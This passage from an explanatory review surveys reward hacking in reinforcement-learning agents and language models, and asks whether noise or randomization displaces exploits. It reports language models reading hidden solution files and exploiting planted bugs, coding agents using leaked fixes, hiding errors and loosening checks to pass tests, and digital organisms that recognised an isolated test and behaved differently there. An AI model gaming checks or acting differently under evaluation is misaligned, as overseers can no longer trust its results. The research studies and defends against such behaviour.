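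NetHack, a dungeon-crawling game from 1987, is a stronger test because it already has a lot of variation, including a new dungeon for each playthrough. Winning means finding an amulet at the bottom and bringing it back to the surface. Agents almost never manage this, so developers usually train them on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters there instead of making progress. This strategy did not need a bug, unlike that of a later NetHack agent, which earned its reward by hallucinating its goal.

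Random dungeons make a memorized list of moves useless, but they don't discourage camping. Every dungeon has early levels, and killing monsters on any of them earns points. Generating more dungeons wouldn't change that, so designers would have to change the score, for instance by awarding fewer points for each additional monster killed on the same level.

### Fake tools in Minecraft

Environment flaws can be just as robust if they lie in a part of the game that never varies. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to use a mouse and keyboard to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. The agent first learned to imitate people in online videos, then trained by trial and error, earning reward when it obtained useful items. Dharna and colleagues describe how it found a way to obtain these items without crafting them. If it clicked an item in the recipe book and closed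 the inventory before the crafting grid filled, the item still appeared in the inventory.

The item was useless and required no materials, but the reward program counted it. For example, the agent could earn the reward for a crafting table without having a real table to make a wooden pickaxe on. This stopped the agent from learning to make and use better tools.

This trick doesn't depend on the landscape, so giving the agent a new world in every episode would not remove it. Within-trial noise might help slightly more, because the agent has to close the inventory before the grid fills, and a delayed click could spoil the attempt. But a failed attempt presumably wastes only a few clicks, so the agent could try again until the trick worked.

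Better preparation did prevent the exploit. Dharna and colleagues also tested a version of the agent that had learned from only the first few minutes of human play, when people nearly always make a crafting table and simple tools, and this version did not fall for it. They suggest that once an agent can craft properly and reach more valuable items, a fake tool loses it more future reward than it brings. Noise is meant to make an exploit less rewarding, but here the exploit was still available and the intended behavior had become more rewarding.

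### Shortcuts in altered Atari games

Agents can also learn to win for the wrong reason. In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position roughly indicates the ball's height. Agents learn to watch that paddle instead of the ball, which works well as long as the computer plays as usual.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) tested such shortcuts by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game was running. In its altered version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The study trained agents with the PPO algorithm on the original and altered games, and asked small groups of people to play both.

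| Game and change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on altered | Trained and tested on altered | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars the same color | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
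| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the agents went from winning comfortably to losing badly. They lost because the change removed the clue they had been using. The altered game was no harder, since agents trained on it scored 18.1 and people did slightly better than before.

Kangaroo contains a true reward loophole. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey while monkeys attack her, and she earns points for punching them. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points as pursuing the goal in the game's manual. With the monkeys gone, agents trained on the original game scored nothing, while people walked safely to the joey and scored 12,200. Agents trained without monkeys also scored nothing, in their case because they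 never reached the joey and so never learned that it was worth points. When the researchers started episodes on randomly chosen floors, some close to the joey, the agents learned to reach it.

In this case, random starts helped because they let the agents discover the intended goal, not because they disrupted an exploit. The researchers had also removed the monkeys, so the result does not show whether random starts alone would have been enough.

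In a larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions at the recommended repeat probability of 0.25. They compared the agents with more than 120 people on altered versions of 15 games. Most of the changes made the games easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stood still.

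People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, while the agents' scores usually fell. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard learning methods, lost more than half its score in 10 games, and the others lost even more. Training with sticky actions had not stopped these agents from depending on details that people didn't need.

In Pong, for example, sticky actions sometimes delay the agent's own paddle, but the opponent's paddle still follows the ball as closely as ever. The agent can still watch the opponent and correct its own paddle when it is slightly out of place. To break this shortcut, designers have to disturb the link between the opponent and the ball. This worked for the agents trained against the motionless opponent, and in CoinRun, varying the coin's position in just 2% of levels had a similar effect.

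An agent can score lower on an altered game because it was using a shortcut, or merely because the screen looks unfamiliar to its neural network. Blüml and colleagues partly addressed this ambiguity by testing agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Color changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores considerably. One group, using simple branching rules to make decisions, lost less than 30% in nine games.

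Most of these shortcuts, like the habit of running to the end of a CoinRun level, are not exploits in the strict sense. The larger study shows that shortcuts persist under sticky actions, but because all its agents trained with that noise, it does not show whether the noise made shortcuts less common.

### Is this displacement?

The claim that noise displaces exploits is stronger than the claim that some exploits survive it, because it requires agents to drop a brittle exploit under noise and then adopt a robust one. None of these cases includes both steps. The NetHack agents faced random dungeons from the beginning, so there is no record of how they would have exploited a fixed one. The CoastRunners agent trained on a single course, and nobody added noise to test whether its behavior would change. In hide-and-seek, agents moved from one flaw to another, but they did so as their opponents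 adapted and the developers made repairs.

Q\*bert would suit a direct test because it has both a brittle trick, the bug, and one that is probably robust, baiting the enemy. Researchers could train many networks with sticky actions and many without, then watch recordings and count how many used the bug, baited the enemy or played through the levels. If the noise made the bug rarer and baiting more common, it would have displaced one exploit with another. If more agents played through the levels instead, the defense would have worked. The experiment would need many networks because the original three training runs ended with average scores that differed by a factor of about 50.

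Developers have little reason to run such experiments when they can remove an exploit directly. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a previously unknown bug in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms and collects keys. The bug occurs when the character jumps from a rope toward a platform where a skull rolls back and forth. Because a key in the first room reappears after a while, an agent can fetch it and repeat the process forever without leaving the level. The researchers wrote a detector that checks the screen for this situation when a reward arrives and, if it finds it, ends that line of play. This fixed the problem but did not show how noise would have affected the exploit.

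Published anecdotes are also a poor guide to how often displacement happens. Collections like the one by Dharna and colleagues record surprises, and it is not very surprising when noise breaks an agent's exploit and the agent then does the intended task. Such successes may be common but unreported.

The case for displacement therefore rests mostly on theory. The examples show that robust exploits exist in many kinds of games, including some with a lot of built-in randomness, but how often agents switch to them is unknown.

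### Stored answers and leaked answers

Language models that write code can similarly satisfy the tests without doing the work. A program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers is a brittle exploit, because it fails when the inputs change. Testers can therefore defend against it by drawing new inputs for every test or keeping the tests hidden. If a program has stored the right answers for 90% of possible inputs, it passes a single random test 90% of the time but passes all of 20 independent tests only about 12% of the time. Most programming tasks have far too many possible inputs for a program to store answers to even a small share of them.

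Random inputs help only if they also change the right answer. Suppose a model has to write a fast GPU kernel (a program for a graphics chip) that averages a million numbers. The tester draws each number at random between 0 and 1 and accepts any answer within 0.001 of the true average. The average of so many numbers is almost exactly 0.5, so a program that ignores its input and always returns 0.5 passes more than 99.9% of the tests. To catch it, the tester would have to vary the range of the numbers so that the correct average changed too.

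Randomization is even less effective against leaked answers. If the testing software leaves the correct answer in the computer's memory and a program can find it there, the program can return the right result for any input, because the leaked answer changes with the input.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, studied leaks by planting them. They gave language models access to a small set of files while the models played text games such as Wordle. Some games had a file containing the solution, and others had an exploitable bug in their source code. Because the researchers had planted these flaws, their software could automatically record whenever a model used one.

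Each run consisted of three games in a row. On average, the 12 models read the hidden solution in 12.7% of their runs and exploited the planted bug in 34.8%. Rates differed widely between models and did not carry over from one type of flaw to another. For instance, GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of its runs.

In longer runs of ten Wordle games, some models took several games to discover the solution file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The secret word changed each game, but this did not block the exploit because the file always contained the current word and the models knew where to find it. Roth and colleagues did not compare fixed games with randomized ones, so they did not measure the effect of variation directly.

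They also found that, for most models and games, cheating became more common as the game became harder. The researchers raised the difficulty by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, not by adding randomness, but noise could plausibly have the same effect if it made honest work harder and left a leak untouched. Explicitly forbidding the models to hack the game reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

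Two teams that trained coding agents in late 2026 found leaks that nobody had planted. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on several kinds of work, including CodeWorld, a set of tasks in which a model adds features to existing software. Copies of the finished code sometimes remained on the computer, for example in build folders or in storage used by installation tools. In one early training run, the model used such leaks in 12.33% of its CodeWorld attempts, and these made up 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. An attempt that used a leak was therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that did not.

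CodeWorld contains thousands of different tasks, so the model could not succeed by memorizing a few solutions. But the tasks were all prepared the same way, and many contained similar leftovers. Solving the tasks legitimately was also hard. When Zhang and colleagues first screened them with another model, it failed all eight attempts on about 83% of them. They responded by removing the leaks they had identified and protecting the test files from tampering.

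The electronics company Xiaomi describes a more elaborate cleanup in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on a family of language models. The models had to repair bugs in old versions of public software, and they found several ways to look up the published fix. One model that was repairing pytest, a tool for testing software, installed a newer release to read the corrected code. Others downloaded the current source files or read the online discussion of the bug.

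Xiaomi's engineers deleted leftover files, removed later changes from each project's history and blocked access to outside networks. They also added training examples in which the model recognizes its mistake and goes back to solving the task. They then had a separate AI agent search the cleaned environments for remaining leaks. It found many ways to cheat that the engineers had not seen during training. The engineers repeated the repairs and searches until the agent could no longer find any.

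This is a little like displacement, although repairs, not noise, caused it. Closing one leak left others open, and a determined search found them. The engineers did not assume that the last search had caught everything, so they kept auditing the models during training, and a grading program gave no reward to attempts with confirmed cheating. Such attempts stayed below 2% of the total throughout the final training runs, though that figure excludes undetected cheating.

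The engineers wanted less randomness in their tests. For bugs with a known fix, they ran the tests eight times and kept the task only if the results were the same every time, since a test with random results can reward a bad repair or penalize a good one. They also avoided random verdicts in their security tasks, where the model has to produce an input that triggers one particular flaw in a program. A large program can crash in dozens of other ways, so a reward for any crash would be easy to exploit. The checking software accepts a crash only if its type and location match the original report.

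Even without a leak, models under pressure to pass more tests learned to hide errors, loosen input checks and change settings just for the evaluation. Such code can pass tests with many different inputs because it makes a program less likely to fail visibly on any input. To discourage it, the engineers had a grading model compare several successful solutions to the same task and give more credit to the better ones. Models trained this way tended to write smaller, more precise repairs that did only what the task required.

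## Behavior that depends on the randomness

Some exploits work only when there is noise. Jakobi's light-seeking robot came to depend on extra noise because its simulator always supplied it. In the cases below, randomness is instead useful because a lucky or surprising outcome raises the score.

Suppose one agent earns 50 points in every episode, and another earns 0 or 100 with equal probability. Their averages are the same, but other scoring rules separate them:

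| What the score pays for | Steady agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
| The average result | 50 | 50 |
| The best of four results | 50 | 94 |
| 100 points for exceeding 90 at least once in four attempts | 0 | 94 |
| The squared error of the best possible prediction | 0 | 2,500 |

Under the last three rules, an agent can score higher by making its results less predictable, so noise that designers add as a defense may help the agent.

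### Performing a task half the time

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. Lehman and colleagues describe how he tried to remove this advantage to study another adaptation, resistance to harmful mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

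Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognize them and stop replicating. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment, so that the organisms could no longer recognize the test by its inputs.

This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms began to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test by not performing it. If it passed, it returned to the normal environment, where performing the task still helped it replicate.

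If an organism performs the task with probability q, it passes one test with probability 1 − q and k independent tests with probability (1 − q)ᵏ:

| How often it performs the task | Passes 1 test | Passes 5 tests | Passes 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Repeated tests would catch most organisms that perform the task often, but they would favor organisms that perform it rarely. Those organisms gain less from the task, so repetition limits the exploit without ending it. Even a low pass rate may not keep these organisms out. An organism that performs the task half the time passes five tests about once in 32 attempts, and if the same mutation keeps recurring, one of the mutants will eventually pass all five, just as a badly timed exploit eventually succeeds with enough retries.

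Randomizing the inputs had changed the noise in the test but not what was measured. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. A single lucky test no longer protected an organism, because any lasting advantage would show up in the lineage's record.

### Waiting for a monster to look like the Oracle

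In the dungeon game NetHack, a character called the Oracle appears at a random place between levels five and nine. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced software for training agents on the game, includes finding the Oracle among its tasks. An agent has to survive a long descent before it can earn any reward on this task.

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added a second reward to try to help the agent. They showed a language model pairs of messages from the game and asked which was the better sign of progress, then trained a small network to turn the model's preferences into a numerical reward. With both rewards, their agent completed the Oracle task about 30% of the time, although Dharna and colleagues report 40%. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

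But the agent almost never went below the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster with a hallucinogen in its body. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made its character hallucinate. While a character hallucinates, the game displays monsters as other, randomly chosen creatures. The agent then found another monster and waited without attacking it. If the monster appeared as the Oracle while nearby, the software declared the task complete.

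Each turn of waiting gives the agent another try, and it needs only one match. Suppose, for illustration, that the game picks a new appearance for the monster every turn from 400 equally likely ones. An agent that stays near one monster for 100 turns then has a 22% chance of seeing it appear as the Oracle, and after 300 turns the chance is 53%. The agent can keep waiting as long as the monster does not kill it and the hallucination lasts.

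An agent trained only on the task's own reward did not discover this trick. The added reward taught the agent to fight and stay alive, which let it survive long enough to find a mold. Klissarov and colleagues also tried giving the language model a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning. The resulting agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle, even though the hallucinations and the faulty check remained.

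To close the loophole, the researchers counted a success only if the agent stood by the Oracle while not hallucinating. Their method still made progress on this version, but with a lower success rate. The fix changed how success was measured, but the game still produced hallucinations and the task still rewarded finding the Oracle. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) acknowledges that agents can hack the original task but still includes it "for completeness".

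### Rewards for surprise

Some training methods pay for surprise on purpose. In a game where points are rare, an agent may wander for a long time without learning anything, so researchers add a bonus for exploring:

rₜ = eₜ + iₜ

Here eₜ is the game's own reward and iₜ is the bonus. A novelty reward is a bonus for reaching situations unlike earlier ones. For example, the bonus for a place the agent has visited n times might be 1/√n. A prediction-error reward uses a network that learns to predict what the agent will see next, and gives the agent a bonus when the prediction is wrong. Both bonuses are meant to shrink as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings.

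In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain that some prediction errors come from a lack of experience and shrink as the agent gains more, while others come from randomness in the environment, which no amount of experience makes predictable. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors could therefore spend all its time watching static on a television, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

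A novelty reward caused a similar problem in Pokémon Red, a long role-playing game. Dharna and colleagues quote the agent's developer, Whidden, whose program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. This worked well at first, and the agent quickly left the starting room and went outdoors. But then it stayed in one part of the first town, which had animated water, flowers and people walking around.

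The animations and moving people kept combining into new screens, and collecting these was easier than walking to the next town. If the water and the flowers each had four animation frames, and two people could each stand on any of 20 squares, one view would produce 4 × 4 × 20 × 20 = 6,400 different screens.

Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map. The fix changed how novelty was measured and left the animations alone. The threshold has to be set carefully, because one that is too high would also ignore new places that look like old ones. Dharna and colleagues consider giving the agent a description of the scene instead of its pixels, but warn that it might then find new ways to trigger novelty in the descriptions.

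### Sticky actions as a source of reward

Sticky actions can create a noisy-TV problem in an otherwise predictable game. Burda and colleagues trained agents with sticky actions and compared two bonuses, keeping the rest of the training system the same. One bonus rewarded agents for errors in predicting the next observation, and the other was their new method, random network distillation. The table also includes agents trained without any bonus.

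| Game | No bonus | Bonus for errors about the next observation | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation moved back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether its next step would take it across, because the game might repeat its previous action instead. The two rooms look different, so a wrong prediction produced a large error. Burda and colleagues saw similar behavior in Private Eye and Pitfall.

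A simplified calculation shows why the reward never runs out. Suppose a step takes the agent into the next room (outcome 1) with probability 0.75 and leaves it where it is (outcome 0) with probability 0.25. The best single prediction is 0.75, and its average squared error is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Without sticky actions, the network could learn the outcome exactly and the error would fall to zero.

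In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with a curiosity bonus scored lower than an agent without one. In Venture, the same kind of bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,712 despite the sticky actions. An agent can avoid getting stuck on a source of randomness if exploring elsewhere yields more reward.

Random network distillation keeps the sticky actions and repairs the reward by using a different prediction problem. A network with fixed, random settings converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list from the same observation. The agent earns a bonus when the second network is wrong. The same observation always produces the same numbers, so there is always a correct answer to learn, even when the next observation is unpredictable.

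The new bonus also had a side effect. Once the agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus for such moments may have stayed high because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

Another approach is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of errors. An agent watching television static would then eventually earn nothing, because its predictions would stop improving. Burda and colleagues note that such methods tend to require a lot of computation. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that most methods that reward prediction errors still learn deterministic models, so the problem remains.

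This trap explains only some of the low scores. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) separates two effects of sticky actions. They attract agents that seek surprise, and they make the game harder because an unlucky repeated action can kill the character. The paper's agent visited nearly as many rooms with sticky actions as without them but spent more of its time in the early rooms, which either effect could explain.

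Some forms of curiosity seem to work well with sticky actions. *See, Hear, Explore* (2020) rewards an agent for finding unfamiliar combinations of images and sounds. Its results with a repeat probability of 0.25 were similar to those without sticky actions. A delayed step changes when the agent sees and hears something, but does not necessarily change which sounds go with which images.

### Disturbances chosen by a learner

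Designers can also train an adversary to choose the disturbances, as in the robust training methods described earlier. But the adversary has a reward too, and it may find its own exploit.

An adversary rewarded only for lowering the agent's score may do best by making the task impossible. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), adversaries in earlier work can also learn faster than the agent and apply overly aggressive disturbances. Domain randomization avoids these problems because it has no adversary.

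Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a method called PAIRED to keep the tasks solvable. It trains two agents in environments that an adversary designs. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to improve, and the antagonist is the adversary's ally. The adversary's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

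regret ≈ (antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's average return)

Neither agent earns any reward in an impossible environment, so the adversary does better by finding tasks that the antagonist can do but the protagonist cannot yet. The adversary built harder mazes as the protagonist improved, and the protagonist solved an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40% of its attempts, compared with none for an agent trained on randomly placed obstacles.

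Dharna and colleagues report that the method went wrong in robotics when the adversary could change the resistance of a simulated robot's joints during an episode. The adversary seemed to make the task noticeably harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist. If two equally skilled agents both score 60 under the same forces, the estimated regret is zero. If the adversary lowers the protagonist's score to 20 and raises the antagonist's to 90, the estimated regret becomes 70, though neither agent's skill has changed.

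The researchers never fully worked out how the adversary told the two agents apart. The agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current position revealed which agent was controlling it. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions that the adversary could recognize.

In the robotics experiment that Dennis and colleagues published, the adversary could not favor one agent in this way. It applied extra forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot, but it saw only the time step, not the robot's state, and both agents received the same forces. Whether or not the researchers chose this design in response to the failed attempt, it fixes the fault by changing the noise while keeping the reward the same.

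This version trained successfully. The forces grew from a tenth of the robot's strength to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. An adversary rewarded only for lowering the agent's score then drove it to zero, while PAIRED kept the task solvable. PAIRED's agents also handled changes in mass and friction better.

An adversary could earn reward by making a task depend on chance, even when the two agents are identical, because the regret formula compares the antagonist's best result with the protagonist's average. Suppose each agent makes four attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, and a success is worth 1. The antagonist succeeds at least once 94% of the time, so the estimated regret averages 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44. It would be zero if both agents always succeeded. Comparing averages would remove this incentive, but Dennis and colleagues found that using the antagonist's best result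 gave the adversary a less noisy training signal.

Later methods that select training levels by estimated regret have a similar weakness. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes a common estimate that averages the amounts by which an agent does better than expected, ignoring the times it does worse. In a game with a lot of chance, a lucky run raises both this estimate and the one described earlier, which relies on the agent's highest return in a level.

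Mead and colleagues instead estimate regret from moments when the agent does worse than expected, and their estimate was better at finding difficult levels. But they derive it for a deterministic environment. With noise, an agent might reach a promising position, play correctly and still lose through bad luck. The level would then receive a high regret score, and a program rewarded for finding high-regret levels could learn to make bad luck more likely.
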